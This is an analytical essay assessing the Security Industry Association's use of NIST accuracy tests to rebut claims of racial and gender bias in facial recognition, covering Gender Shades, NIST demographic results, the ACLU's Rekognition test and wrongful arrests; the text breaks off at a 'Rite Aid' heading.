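# How the Security Industry Association uses NIST accuracy tests to answer claims of racial and gender bias in facial recognition

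## What does the Security Industry Association argue, and is it right about Gender Shades?

Face recognition is software that compares images of faces to decide whether they show the same person. People use it to unlock phones, border officers to check passports, and police to search photo databases for suspects. Since 2018, critics have argued that it makes more mistakes on women and on people with dark skin. In May 2019, San Francisco barred its own agencies from using it. The Security Industry Association (SIA), an American trade group, rejects the charge of bias. It relies mostly on accuracy tests by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency.

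### SIA and the NIST tests

The Security Industry Association (SIA) represents security companies and said it had over 1,000 members in its 2019 press statement, *SIA Applauds NIST Study on Facial Recognition*. It represents large face recognition vendors, including NEC, IDEMIA and Clearview AI, according to Kern's 2020 news report for Bloomberg Government, *Facial Recognition Tech Finds Public Support in Industry Survey*.

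The Security Industry Association opposes bans on facial recognition and several milder rules. Its *Face Facts* (2019), published a few weeks after the San Francisco vote, objects to proposals that would require police to show probable cause before running a search, search only for people accused of serious crimes, or search only mugshots. On probable cause, it argues that officers cannot show it against someone whose identity they do not yet know. The association accepts rules on transparency and accountability, and its *SIA Principles for the Responsible and Effective Use of Facial Recognition Technology* acknowledges "legitimate concerns" about effects on minorities.

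NIST has tested face recognition for more than 20 years. Its testing programme was called the Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) until 2023 and is now the Face Recognition Technology Evaluation (FRTE). Developers submit algorithms voluntarily. NIST runs them on photographs that government agencies have collected, such as mugshots and visa pictures, and publishes the error rates.

*Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019), the study at the centre of this dispute, sets no pass mark. It states that nobody had formally specified, for any biometric application, how large a difference between groups was tolerable, and that naming a product did not imply endorsing it. It also describes the submitted algorithms as prototypes, which customers could not necessarily buy as finished products. A good NIST result therefore applies to the algorithm that a developer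 chose to submit, and a police department may be using a different one.

### How a system decides that two faces match

A neural network converts each photograph into a list of numbers, called a feature vector or template. A second component compares two of these lists and produces a similarity score on a scale the vendor chooses. The operator sets a threshold, and the system declares a match when the score reaches it.

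Suppose the scale runs from 0 to 1 and a tester feeds in ten pairs of photographs. The five pairs that show the same person score 0.95, 0.91, 0.88, 0.82 and 0.74. The five that show different people score 0.79, 0.61, 0.45, 0.30 and 0.22. With the threshold at 0.85, the system accepts none of the different-person pairs but misses two of the same-person pairs. At 0.70, it accepts all five same-person pairs, but also the different-person pair that scored 0.79. No threshold gets all ten right, because that pair scored higher than the same-person pair at 0.74.

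A system's false non-match rate is the share of genuine pairs it misses, which is 40% at the higher threshold here. Its false match rate is the share of different-person pairs it accepts, which rises from zero to 20% as the threshold drops. Real systems have far lower error rates, and small changes in the threshold have large effects on them. For one algorithm that Grother and colleagues tested on mugshots, cutting the threshold by 8%, from 1.3977 to 1.2860, raised the false match rate among white men from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000.

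These two rates apply to verification, or one-to-one (1:1) comparison, where the system checks a claimed identity against a single stored image. In identification, or one-to-many (1:N) search, the system compares one image with a gallery of N enrolled people, and each comparison is another chance for a false match. If a system treats each comparison separately and has a false match rate of 1 in 100,000, a search of a million strangers will produce about ten false matches on average, while a search of the 250 passengers on a flight will produce one about once every 400 searches. Testers of one-to-many systems therefore report a false positive identification rate, which is the share of searches for people absent from the gallery that still return someone at or above the threshold.

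Most operators apply one fixed threshold to everybody. If photos of two different people tend to get higher similarity scores in one group than in another, the first group will have more false matches at that threshold. NIST calls such a difference in error rates between groups a demographic differential.

Much of the argument over Gender Shades depends on the difference between face classification and face recognition. A classifier assigns a single photograph to a category, such as male or female. It doesn't compare the face with another or produce a similarity score.

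### SIA's case in three documents

The Security Industry Association (SIA) published *Face Facts* in June 2019, six months before NIST's large study of demographic differences in accuracy. SIA conceded that some algorithms had more difficulty with women and certain ethnic groups, but argued that a statistical inconsistency is not "bias" as people ordinarily use the word. It also denied that algorithms did worse "across the board" for African Americans and women. It relied mainly on evidence of general progress, citing NIST's finding that software became 20 times better at searching a database between 2014 and 2018. It dismissed a 2018 test of Amazon's software by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), arguing that the ACLU had set the threshold for a match too low.

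Jake Parker, SIA's senior director of government relations, wrote the second document, *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* (2020), after NIST's study appeared. He argued that NIST had found the technology working far better across racial groups than the press had reported, with "undetectable" differences in the most accurate algorithms. He reasoned that if bias were inherent in the technology, no developer could have removed it. He added that one group's error rate can be many times another's while both are very small, and that a human analyst reviews the results wherever the consequences for a person are serious.

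The third document is the Security Industry Association's *What Science Really Says About Facial Recognition Accuracy and Bias Concerns*, which SIA first published in July 2021 and updated in July 2026. *Security Industry Association Publishes Analysis on What Science Really Says*, a notice in the trade magazine SDM, credits the first version to Parker and to David Ray of Rank One Computing. Rank One sells face recognition software, so Ray had a direct commercial interest in the conclusion, and SIA has one through its members.

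The Security Industry Association (SIA) argues that the evidence critics cite most is "either irrelevant, obsolete, nonscientific or misrepresented". The four adjectives correspond to four pieces of evidence: Gender Shades, a 2012 study with FBI involvement, the ACLU test and NIST's own 2019 report. SIA's target has widened. Biometric Update's *SIA blasts misrepresentation of facial recognition studies* quoted the original as a reply to "proponents of banning" the technology, while in the 2026 text SIA replies to proponents of "restricting" it. In places, SIA also confuses false negatives with false matches in the 2026 text. It gives 0.0001% as a "false negative" rate, but NIST fixes the false match rate at that level, as SIA's own note further down the page makes clear.

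### What Gender Shades tested

Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, asked whether commercial software could tell men from women equally well across skin types. Joy Buolamwini was a graduate student at the MIT Media Lab and Timnit Gebru worked at Microsoft Research. (SIA attributes the paper to "a grad student researcher", which leaves out Gebru.)

They built a new set of faces because light-skinned people made up about 80% of one standard benchmark and 86% of another. The new set held official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist determined each person's skin type on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale, and the two researchers counted the first three types as lighter and the last three as darker. In April and May 2017 they ran the portraits through gender classifiers from Microsoft, IBM and Face++,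 a Chinese company. The software labelled the following share of each group with the wrong gender:

| | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Everyone | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |

IBM's classifier got the gender wrong for about 94 of roughly 270 darker-skinned women and one of roughly 385 lighter-skinned men. A buyer who saw only its overall accuracy of 88% would not have known which groups it misclassified most often.

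Buolamwini and Gebru checked whether poorer photographs of African members explained the gap by looking at South Africa alone, where the pictures were consistent and the parliament included both lighter- and darker-skinned members. The pattern held, with error rates for darker-skinned women of 23.8%, 36.0% and 33.1%. They wrote that darker skin might not be fully responsible, and might go together with facial geometry or styles of presenting gender that were scarce in the training data. IBM researchers later concluded that skin type by itself had a minimal effect on the classifier's decision. That finding bears on why the gap existed but doesn't show that there was no gap.

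### SIA's objections

SIA mainly objects that Gender Shades tested classification, so it doesn't show how accurately any system matches faces. This is correct, and NIST makes the same point. Grother and colleagues blamed "a confusion in terminology" for the wide use of the MIT work as evidence that face recognition is biased, and explained that classifiers work differently. Gender Shades therefore doesn't support the claim that face recognition misidentifies dark-skinned women 35% of the time.

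The mistake spread mainly through press coverage. In *Note to Press*, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, complained that The New York Times had described Amazon's sale of face recognition to police and then reported error rates for guessing gender. Buolamwini and Gebru put "gender classification" in their subtitle and left identification and verification to future work. But their introduction discusses police face recognition and the danger of a false accusation, so a hurried reader could easily confuse gender classification with face recognition.

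Parker's use of NIST on this point is less reliable. He quotes Grother and colleagues as finding that "to the extent there are demographic differentials, they are much smaller", but omits the rest of the comparison, "than those that "(correctly) motivated criticisms of the 2017-era gender classification algorithms". The cut removes NIST's judgement that the criticism was deserved. It also hides that the passage concerns only false non-matches, and so cannot support a general statement about both kinds of error. Elsewhere in the report, Grother and colleagues call the MIT studies "a cautionary tale" because they showed that group membership can have a sizeable effect on software that processes faces and that developers differ widely in quality, neither of which Parker mentions.

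SIA's second objection, that the software dates from 2017, is also true. The best evidence comes from Buolamwini herself, who repeated the test with Inioluwa Raji on the same portraits in August 2018, after all three companies had released new versions. The gap between the best- and worst-served groups had fallen from 20.8 to 1.5 percentage points at Microsoft and from 33.7 to 3.6 at Face++, and had roughly halved at IBM, to 16.7. The 2017 figures were therefore out of date within about a year and don't describe current products.

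In the same audit, Raji and Buolamwini also tested two vendors beyond the original three and found error rates for darker-skinned women of 31.4% at Amazon and 22.5% at Kairos. ITIF objected that the researchers had ignored the confidence score that comes with each prediction, and that both vendors had updated their software since the test. The first objection is partly fair, because Amazon advised customers to act only on predictions with at least 99% confidence where mistakes could hurt someone. That objection would matter less for the original study, in which Microsoft and Face++ returned a label with no score.

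SIA's third objection is the weakest. SIA reports that IBM "immediately challenged" the result and that IBM's own replication suggested an error rate of 3.5%, "not 35%". But IBM had changed the product. MIT News quoted Ruchir Puri, chief architect of IBM's Watson system, on "a new model" with a different neural network and more balanced data, and IBM said in 2018 that an update had cut the error rate of its face analysis service nearly tenfold. The 3.5% is best read as IBM's measurement of the new version. It does not refute the 34.7% that Gender Shades reported for the old one, although SIA's wording implies that the paper was wrong by a factor of ten.

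The 3.46% error rate is also IBM's figure for its own product. When Raji and Buolamwini tested IBM's newer release on the original portraits, it still misclassified about 17% of darker-skinned women. ITIF compares IBM's 3.46% with a figure of 16.97%, which it attributes to the initial study. That study reported 34.7%, and 16.97% fits Raji and Buolamwini's follow-up. IBM and the follow-up used different photographs and treated confidence scores differently, which may explain part of the gap between their figures.

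### What the study can support

Buolamwini herself has used Gender Shades to argue about face recognition. In May 2019 she told a US House committee that recognition is one of a broader set of face analysis tasks, all of which need oversight. In *Written Testimony of Joy Buolamwini*, Buolamwini (2019) then pointed to error rates in gender classification as high as 47% for women with skin types associated with blackness. She noted that a coin toss would get gender wrong 50% of the time, and that a system looking for one face among thousands or millions "must deal with much larger odds".

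That inference does not hold, because a matching system does not guess gender to reach its answer. It compares feature vectors from a network trained to tell individuals apart, and a face that a classifier puts in the wrong category may still be easy to distinguish from other faces. NIST's results support this. On mugshots, false non-match rates were lowest for Black people, although false matches followed a different pattern, and no one could have predicted either result from the classification figures.

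But in making her case to Congress, Buolamwini also cited a 2019 study of eleven commercial face recognition systems, in which skin reflectance affected accuracy more than any other trait examined. She asked for a moratorium on police use until regulations were in place, and argued that people could abuse the technology however accurate it became. Showing that Gender Shades is about something else does not answer those arguments.

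My reading of the evidence would be unfair to the study if it stopped at what the numbers cannot do.

Gender Shades showed that face software sold by three companies failed far more often on one group than on another, and that a single accuracy figure hid the difference. That is a good reason to demand separate results by sex and skin type for face recognition too. The paper does not estimate how often a police search returns the wrong person, or whether that person is more likely to be Black.

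The 2012 study by Brendan Klare and colleagues did test face recognition. According to SIA, it found that several algorithms were 5 to 10% less likely to retrieve the matching photograph of a Black person than of someone from another group. SIA calls those algorithms obsolete because they predate deep learning. That is a fair reason not to quote the figures as current, but it doesn't show whether newer software has closed the gap.

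## What do NIST's tests show about differences between groups?

NIST's December 2019 study tested much newer software than Klare had. Grother and colleagues ran 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people. The photographs came from four US government collections: mugshots, portraits of applicants for immigration benefits, visa photographs, and pictures of travellers at the border. Only the mugshots had race labels. For the rest, the researchers used country of birth as a proxy and included only 24 countries with little long-distance immigration.

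False positive (false match) rates often varied between groups by factors of 10 to more than 100, while false negative (missed match) rates usually varied by a factor of less than 3. Grother and colleagues called this contrast their main result.

On the immigration portraits, false positives were most common among people born in West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and least common among Eastern Europeans. Women had two to five times as many as men, and rates were also higher among children and the elderly. On American mugshots, American Indians had the highest rates. One of the more accurate algorithms, from Imperial College London, falsely matched American Indian women at 68 times the rate of white men. Grother and colleagues compared a hundredfold rise in the false match rate to replacing a four-digit PIN with a two-digit one.

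The two errors also seem to have different causes. False negatives depend heavily on the photograph. Black people had the lowest false negative rates on mugshots, while people born in Africa often had the highest on border pictures, where bright backgrounds left dark faces underexposed. False positive rates differed between groups even on good portraits. The 2019 study did not try to explain why. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, a set of slides last updated in December 2025, attributes the differences to developers not using diverse enough training data, or not training their algorithms to equalise false positive rates.

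### "Undetectable" differences

NIST used the word "undetectable" more narrowly than SIA suggests. Grother and colleagues applied it to group differences in false positives in one-to-many searches, and called this an "important exception" to the general pattern. They named six developers for whose search algorithms this was true, including Idemia and NEC. The finding does not extend to one-to-one checks, such as unlocking a phone, or to every kind of error.

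The exception does support Parker's argument that bias is not inherent in the technology. Grother and colleagues reasoned similarly about several Chinese algorithms that gave no more false matches on East Asian faces than on Eastern European ones. They concluded that high false match rates for East Asian faces were "not inevitable".

NIST found differences in most of the algorithms it evaluated, including accurate ones such as Imperial's, so SIA is wrong to accuse critics of seizing on "the very lowest performers". But SIA fairly objects to one claim it attributes to critics, that African Americans were "up to 100 times more likely to be misidentified than white men". The hundredfold differences NIST described were for people born in Africa or East Asia. For Black women in American mugshots, NIST reported increases of about tenfold.

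### Do large ratios of tiny rates matter?

Parker has some good evidence that large ratios can matter little. In the mugshot test, only four of 116 algorithms had a false match rate above 1% for any group. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation interpreted NIST's data the same way in its January 2020 report *The Critics Were Wrong*. Parker quotes the foundation's view that algorithms can "have different error rates for different demographics but still be highly accurate".

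His own example is the Imperial algorithm, which has a false match rate of 0.1% for Black women and 0.025% for Black men. He notes that these are 10 and 2.5 times the rate for white men, which must therefore be 0.01%. His point is reasonable for one-to-one checks, since the algorithm rejects 999 in 1,000 impostors even at the highest of these rates.

In a search, however, the chance of at least one false match grows with the size of the gallery. If each comparison is independent, that chance is 1 − (1 − FMR)^N, where FMR is the false match rate and N is the number of people in the gallery. The table applies this formula to Parker's figures, for galleries containing only people from the same group as the person searched. The two smaller sizes are his examples of small galleries: the people allowed into a building and the passengers on a flight.

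| | False match rate | 24 people | 250 people | 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | 0.1% | 2.4% | 22% | 63% |
| Black men | 0.025% | 0.6% | 6% | 22% |
| White men | 0.01% | 0.2% | 2.5% | 10% |

Parker is right that small galleries limit false matches. But with a gallery of 1,000 people, a Black woman who is not in it would more often than not falsely match someone in it. An operator with a large gallery would normally raise the threshold, which would lower every figure in the table but would not by itself close the gap between the groups.

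NIST has also responded to this argument. In one slide, it answers the reaction "so what?" to the 2019 study by saying that small false match rates should grow with the size of the gallery when a system searches by making one-to-one comparisons. In another, it uses the example of a casino that checks 10,000 visitors a day against 500 known cheats. Even with a false match rate of one in a million, the casino should expect about five false alarms a day.

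This reply is limited because, as NIST states, the formula does not describe some search algorithms. These adjust each score based on the rest of the gallery, or organise the gallery so that they never make all N comparisons, and their false positive rates can stay roughly flat as the gallery grows. The six developers with "undetectable" differences had supplied algorithms with these flat rates. Whether Parker's small numbers stay small therefore depends on which search algorithm an agency has bought.

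### Are white men matched least accurately?

The Security Industry Association (SIA) cites NIST data from June 2026 in which each of the top 100 algorithms was more than 99.5% accurate on mugshots of Black men, Black women, white men and white women. Ninety-nine of those algorithms were least accurate for white men. SIA concludes that this evaluation "finds no evidence of demographic bias".

Accuracy here means the share of same-person pairs that the software matches when the false match rate is one in a million. (SIA mislabels this false match rate as a rate of "false negatives".) The claim is plausible as a statement about missed matches. It fits the 2019 results on mugshots, although Grother and colleagues cautioned that Black people's low rates of missed matches might reflect the time between photographs rather than race.

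The figures cannot show which group has more false matches, because they compare the groups at the same false match rate. In the 2019 report, NIST drew a separate curve for each group, plotting its false non-match rate against its own false match rate. Symbols on the curves marked a single threshold, and they fell at different false match rates for different groups. Comparing the groups at the same false match rate therefore requires a different threshold for each group. SIA's caption says that white men have a higher false non-match rate "at every FMR", which suggests that SIA read the 2026 curves this way.

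Almost no real system works like that. With the Imperial algorithm, the threshold that produced a false match rate of 0.01% for white men produced a rate of 0.1% for Black women. Grother and colleagues warned that studies which fix the false match rate end up "hiding excursions in false positive rates". They applied this objection even-handedly, discounting one study partly on this ground although it had reported better results for white people and men.

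### What does 97.2% accuracy mean?

The Security Industry Association (SIA) also says that all of the top 100 algorithms were at least 97.2% accurate for West African women aged 65 to 99, the group with the worst results of the 50 tested. It argues that dividing the data so finely draws attention to relative gaps and obscures how accurate the algorithms are in absolute terms.

The number appears to be one minus a false match rate. NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, which summarizes its one-to-one results, gives each algorithm's highest false match rate among 50 groups, defined by five regions, five age groups and two sexes. Its table of missed matches gives the best and worst results by region only. One of the December 2025 slides also suggests that the number comes from a false match rate. It shows that NIST tested a recent algorithm from the company Innovatrics and found a false match rate of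 about 1 in 72, or 1.4%, for Nigerian women over 65 and about 1 in 16,000 for Polish men aged 20 to 35.

On this reading, an algorithm at the bottom of SIA's range wrongly matches 2.8% of pairs of older West African women. NIST sets the threshold so that the overall rate is 0.003%, more than 900 times lower. Some of that gap may come from how NIST pairs people. It calculates each group's rate by comparing people of the same sex, age group and region, who look more alike than randomly chosen strangers, and the overall rate may include more mixed pairs. The Nigerian and Polish rates both come from same-group pairs, and they still differ by a factor of more than 200.

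A rate of 2.8% is also high in absolute terms. It means 28,000 errors in every million comparisons, far more than the "single error among millions of comparisons" that SIA cautions can affect these percentages. If a search made simple one-to-one comparisons at that threshold, searching a gallery of 25 older West African women would produce a false match about half the time.

### Does Somali visa fraud explain the gap?

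SIA has become more confident that problems with the data explain much of Somalia's high false match rate. In 2020, Parker called Somalia's rates "very significant outliers that are not fully explained". One accurate algorithm had a rate of about 1% for Somalia and 0.07% for neighbouring Ethiopia, whose largest ethnic groups he described as closely related to Somalis. He suggested that labelling errors or differences in how the photographs were taken might be the cause. By 2026, SIA said it had "become clear" that fraudulent Somali data caused much of the difference NIST reported. It said that the same people had applied for visas under several names, and that the algorithms had correctly matched them.

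Grother and colleagues had already considered labelling errors in 2019 and rejected them as the explanation. The idea was plausible, because if one person were enrolled under two names, NIST would count a correct match as false. But the figure for Somali men rested on 1.7 million comparisons involving 1,974 men. False matches were also common between Somalis and Ethiopians, and so many people are unlikely to have been enrolled under both nationalities. The average similarity score was also very high with every algorithm, and a few duplicates would barely change an average.

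A rough calculation also suggests that fraud was not the main cause. With the Imperial algorithm, about 0.68% of comparisons between different Somali men aged 35 to 50 produced a match. If duplicates alone explained this, each real person would have had about 14 of the 1,974 identities. Fraud could still explain part of Somalia's unusually high rate, which the NIST researchers said needed further work.

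SIA adds that NIST has since dropped Somalia from its ongoing evaluation because of fraud. The country charts in the December 2025 slides do leave out both Somalia and Ethiopia, but NIST gives no reason.

More importantly, the gap between groups remains when Somalia is excluded. In 2019, the Imperial algorithm's false match rate was about 18 times as high for Ghanaian men as for Polish men, and almost 40 times as high for Ethiopian men. In the newer charts, which leave out Somalia, the Innovatrics algorithm's rate was still about 15 times as high for Ghanaian men aged 20 to 35 as for Polish men of the same age. The tenfold difference between Black women and white men comes from American mugshots, not visa data, and SIA itself describes the identity labels on those mugshots as "firmly established".

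### The latest search results

NIST now publishes one-to-many results for eight groups: men and women from Eastern Europe, West Africa, East Asia and South Asia. It searches high-quality portraits against a gallery of about 350,000 people photographed at the border. NIST sets each algorithm's threshold so that 0.2% of searches for Eastern European women who are not in the gallery return a false match.

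Algorithms vary widely on this test. One algorithm that NIST highlights had a false positive identification rate about 200 times as high for East Asian women as for Eastern European women. With another, no group's rate was more than three times that of Eastern European women.

The make-up of the gallery affects these numbers. It holds 94,115 East Asian women and 10,675 West African women, so a search for an East Asian woman has many more chances of producing a false match. NIST therefore also divides each group's rate by the number of its members in the gallery, to estimate the underlying false match rate. By this estimate, one algorithm's rate for West African women was about 60 times its rate for Eastern European women and 125 times its rate for Eastern European men. Another algorithm's rate for West African women was about four times its rate for Eastern European women. The estimate is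 unreliable for algorithms that do not compare the searched photo with each gallery photo separately.

These results support SIA's view that developers can make the differences small, but they don't show that small differences are typical of good software. NIST says that today's leading algorithms are very accurate but generally distribute errors unevenly across groups. It advises operators to know their own algorithm and to set the threshold based on the group with the most false positives. Doing so causes more missed matches for everyone.

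## What do the ACLU's test and police use show about errors in practice?

NIST tests algorithms in a laboratory, whereas in July 2018 the ACLU tested a product that Amazon was already selling to police. Critics of face recognition still cite the result.

### The test of Amazon Rekognition

Amazon Rekognition is a cloud service that can search a collection of photos for faces resembling the one in a new picture. *Amazon's Face Recognition Falsely Matched 28 Members of Congress With Mugshots* (Snow, 2018) describes a test of the service by the ACLU of Northern California. For a total of $12.33, the group loaded 25,000 publicly available arrest photos into Rekognition and searched them for all 535 sitting members of Congress. It left the match threshold at Amazon's default, a similarity score of 80%.

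Rekognition matched 28 members to other people's arrest photos. The searches involved about 13.4 million comparisons, so if the software checked every pair, it made one false match in roughly 480,000 comparisons. That rate is very low, but it still produced false matches for 5.2% of the members.

Snow reported that people of colour made up nearly 40% of the false matches but only 20% of Congress. SIA gives the number as 11 of the 28 false matches. Snow's list appears to contain 12, six Black members and six Hispanic members, which would make the share 43%. With 11, about 10% of the members of colour had a false match, compared with 4% of the white members. Gizmodo's Australian site reported a 39% "error rate" for non-white members, but 39% is their share of the false matches.

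Chance is an unlikely explanation. If each false match had a 20% probability of involving a person of colour, 11 or more of the 28 would involve one only about 1.5% of the time.

The algorithm could still be equally accurate for each group, because a member's risk of a false match also depends on whose photos are in the gallery. False matches occur mostly between people of the same sex and race, and Snow does not give the racial make-up of the arrest photos. Suppose, for simplicity, that the software confuses people only within two groups, white people and people of colour, and does so equally often in each. It would then produce the ACLU's result if a little over 70% of the arrest photos showed people of colour. If most of the photos showed white people, the algorithm's error rates would have to differ between the groups by more than the raw figures suggest. The test therefore gives a reason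 to suspect a demographic differential in Rekognition, but it can't establish one or measure its size.

### Amazon's answer

Amazon objected to the test's 80% confidence threshold. Route Fifty's *Why confidence matters in facial recognition systems* (2018) quotes a spokesperson saying that 80% was acceptable for "photos of hot dogs, chairs, animals" but not for identifying people, and that Amazon guided police to use at least 95%. Amazon soon raised that figure to 99% in *Amazon recommends 99% or higher confidence match* (2018), where Matt Wood, who ran its deep learning business, defended the 80% default for general purposes. Wood also reported that Amazon had repeated the test at 99% on a much larger collection, which SIA puts at 850,000 images, and found no false matches.

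The ACLU (2018) replied that Amazon had moved from a threshold of 80% to 95% to 99% within 48 hours. It also pointed to a June 2017 blog post that Amazon wrote with the sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, explaining how to search arrest photos with Rekognition. The post's example used an 85% threshold.

Amazon's rerun shows that the threshold strongly affects the number of false matches. Any system can reach zero false matches if its threshold is high enough, but it will then miss more correct matches. Gizmodo's *Defense of Amazon’s Face Recognition Tool Undermined* describes a slide from the Washington County sheriff's office in which a correct match scored 96.03%, too low to appear in a search with a 99% threshold.

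### SIA's objections to the test

SIA calls the test "intentionally skewed", mainly because of the 80% threshold. That complaint is reasonable, since a stricter threshold would have removed some of the 28 false matches and perhaps all of them. The 5.2% figure therefore doesn't measure the error rate of a police search. SIA also fairly objects that the ACLU did not report the similarity scores of the false matches, which would have shown how many of the 28 remained at 95% or 99%.

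The accusation that the ACLU acted intentionally is much weaker, because the ACLU used the setting that Amazon supplied with the product, and Amazon's published example for police was only five points higher.

SIA is also mistaken to object that the ACLU never indicated that the database held any genuine photos of the members, "so of course" any candidates were the wrong people. NIST measures false positives the same way, by searching for people who are absent from the gallery. The correct result of such a search is no match, which Rekognition returned for 507 of the 535 members. The ACLU's test could not measure how often Rekognition finds a person who is in the database, but the ACLU did not claim that it could.

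SIA's reliance on the 99% setting also conflicts with its own account of police work. SIA says that Amazon recommended 99% for "actual law enforcement investigative usage". But Parker, writing for SIA in February 2020, argued that police investigations produce a fixed number of candidates regardless of their scores. If Parker is right, Amazon's rerun tested a kind of search that investigators generally don't run.

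### Searches without a threshold

Washington County, the only police client that Amazon had acknowledged, worked the way Parker describes. Its spokesperson told Gizmodo, "We do not set nor do we utilize a confidence threshold." According to *About-Face*, an analysis by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), the system returned the five most similar faces however low they scored. Amazon then defended the practice by saying that people reviewed every lead, and later went back to recommending a 99% threshold.

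The sheriff's office had a reasonable case for searching this way. It told Gizmodo that it treated the results as leads and barred investigators from taking enforcement action on a lead alone. Gizmodo found no evidence that the office had abused the software.

In a search of this kind, the software ranks the gallery by similarity and shows the top few or top fifty faces. If the person in the crime-scene photo isn't in the gallery, every face on the list is wrong, so the false positive identification rate is 100% for every group. Grother and colleagues concluded that differences between groups in the algorithm's false positives therefore become "immaterial".

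Parker quotes that word to argue that the largest differences NIST found do not matter in police investigations. He is right about the number of false candidates, but he omits the next sentence, in which Grother and colleagues wrote that "what matters then is the human response", and that the evidence shows human ability to be poor and varied, even when reviewers have unlimited time. They added that performance differs by race and sex, and depends particularly on how the reviewer's race and sex relate to those of the person in the photograph. A search without a threshold can therefore still produce unequal errors, because a person must decide whether a candidate is the suspect or a lookalike.

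The same problem limits the figures that SIA gives for investigative searches. It reports that the top 100 developers' software finds the matching photo 99.74% to 99.94% of the time in a database of up to 12 million images. Those percentages describe searches for people who are in the database, so they don't measure what happens when the culprit is not. *When it Comes to Facial Recognition*, an ACLU commentary by Gerchick and Cagle (2024), adds that police often set their systems to return many candidates, sometimes hundreds, and that an officer may pick the wrong face even when the right one is on the list.

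### How well do people check the results?

Parker's main evidence for human review is a 2018 NIST study, which he summarises as showing that software combined with trained human review is more accurate than either alone. NIST announced it under the headline "Face Recognition Experts Perform Better With AI as Partner". Such experts may do very well with an algorithm's help while the ordinary investigators and witnesses who look at candidate lists do badly. The study is therefore compatible with the bleaker evidence that Grother and colleagues cite, and it supports SIA's argument only where a police department employs trained examiners. In Washington County, Amazon supplied documentation and technical support, but the investigators who used Rekognition received no direct training, according to Gizmodo.

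A reviewer may also be unable to catch or correct the mistakes that matter most. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* (2026) points out that the software is often more accurate than people, and that its errors tend to fall on difficult cases.

SIA itself has asked for government testing of the whole process, including trained human review. That would address the gap directly.

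### Wrongful arrests

In February 2020, Parker wrote that American police had used face recognition for more than a decade "without any example of it contributing to a mistaken arrest or imprisonment". He suggested that human review might explain this record.

The claim was out of date within months. Detroit police had arrested Robert Williams for theft in January 2020 after a false match, and his case became public that June. Parker could not have been expected to know about the arrest. But the lack of known cases was weak evidence that none existed, because a suspect may never learn that police used a face search to identify him.

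The ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026) gives the latest count, 15 people wrongfully arrested. Three months earlier, in March 2026, the Federation of American Scientists had counted at least nine. Both totals include only cases that became public, so the true number is probably higher. In September 2026, *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (Payne, 2026) described the arrest of another innocent man in Jacksonville, who may be among the ACLU's 15.

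The fifteenth case is Robert Dillon's. Dillon is a crabber from Fort Myers, Florida. Police were looking for a man who had tried to lure a young girl at a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, more than 300 miles from Dillon's home. They ran grainy surveillance photos through a face recognition system, which returned Dillon as a match. A restaurant employee then picked him out of a photo lineup. According to Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man*, the police obtained a warrant on that evidence alone.

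The police also had evidence suggesting that Dillon was not the suspect. The ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v. City of Jacksonville Beach*, a summary of the lawsuit Dillon filed in June 2026, alleges that the warrant application left out that the suspect was a "regular" at the restaurant, that Dillon had said he had never been to the city, and that a search of licence plate records had found no trace of his car nearby. CBS News also reports an allegation that the police never showed the victim any photographs.

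Police also arrested Christopher Gatlin, in 2020, for a brutal assault after a facial recognition search of a grainy picture showing a hooded, partly hidden face. The Federation of American Scientists says that nobody could have expected a reliable identification from such an image, and that the police had no corroborating evidence. Gatlin spent 17 months in jail and needed two years to clear his name.

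A photo lineup often fails to provide an independent check on the software. The algorithm selects the suspect because he resembles the person in the crime-scene image. Police then place his photo among those of five "fillers" who weren't selected this way, and a witness who remembers the culprit's face is likely to choose the closest lookalike. The ACLU of Florida says this problem contributed to the arrests of Williams and two other people in Detroit, Michael Oliver and Porcha Woodruff. Woodruff was eight months pregnant when police held her for 11 hours over a carjacking, although surveillance footage showed the carjacker was not pregnant.

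Fifteen known cases are few compared with the number of searches police run. According to the Federation of American Scientists, New York's police alone made 2,878 arrests following face recognition searches in their first five years of using the technology. Nobody can calculate an error rate from these numbers, though, because the known cases come from lawsuits and news reports, and some people arrested after a false match may have accepted a plea or never learned about the match.

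The cases are also ambiguous evidence about race. Most of the people wrongly arrested are Black, which fits the higher false match rates that NIST found for Black faces in mugshots. The same pattern could arise if police searched more often for Black suspects, or if Black people made up a large share of the photos they searched. A white grandmother from Tennessee was also jailed, for nearly six months, over a bank fraud in North Dakota, a state she had never visited. *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman* (McConvey, 2026) reports her allegation that police treated the search result as probable cause without corroborating it.

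Parker had relied on human judgement to stop the software's mistakes from hurting anyone. In these cases it failed, even if careless policing caused most of the arrests, as a defender of the technology could reasonably say. SIA's July 2026 update does not repeat Parker's claim or mention the arrests.

### Are NIST's photographs too good?

The images in the Dillon and Gatlin cases were far worse than passport photos. Gerchick and Cagle argue that no laboratory test reproduces police conditions, because testers don't have the photo databases that local departments search and can't cover the full range of poor images that officers submit.

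SIA answers that NIST's tests include mugshots, webcam pictures and border photographs of varying quality, and galleries as large as those available to police. This fairly answers the objection that NIST uses only studio portraits, but it is less helpful on bias. NIST's current search results by sex and region of birth start from high-quality portraits, so they do not show how the differences between groups change when the search begins with a blurred still from a shop's security camera. The Federation of American Scientists thinks the differences may be larger in such conditions, but also harder to measure.

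### Rite Aid

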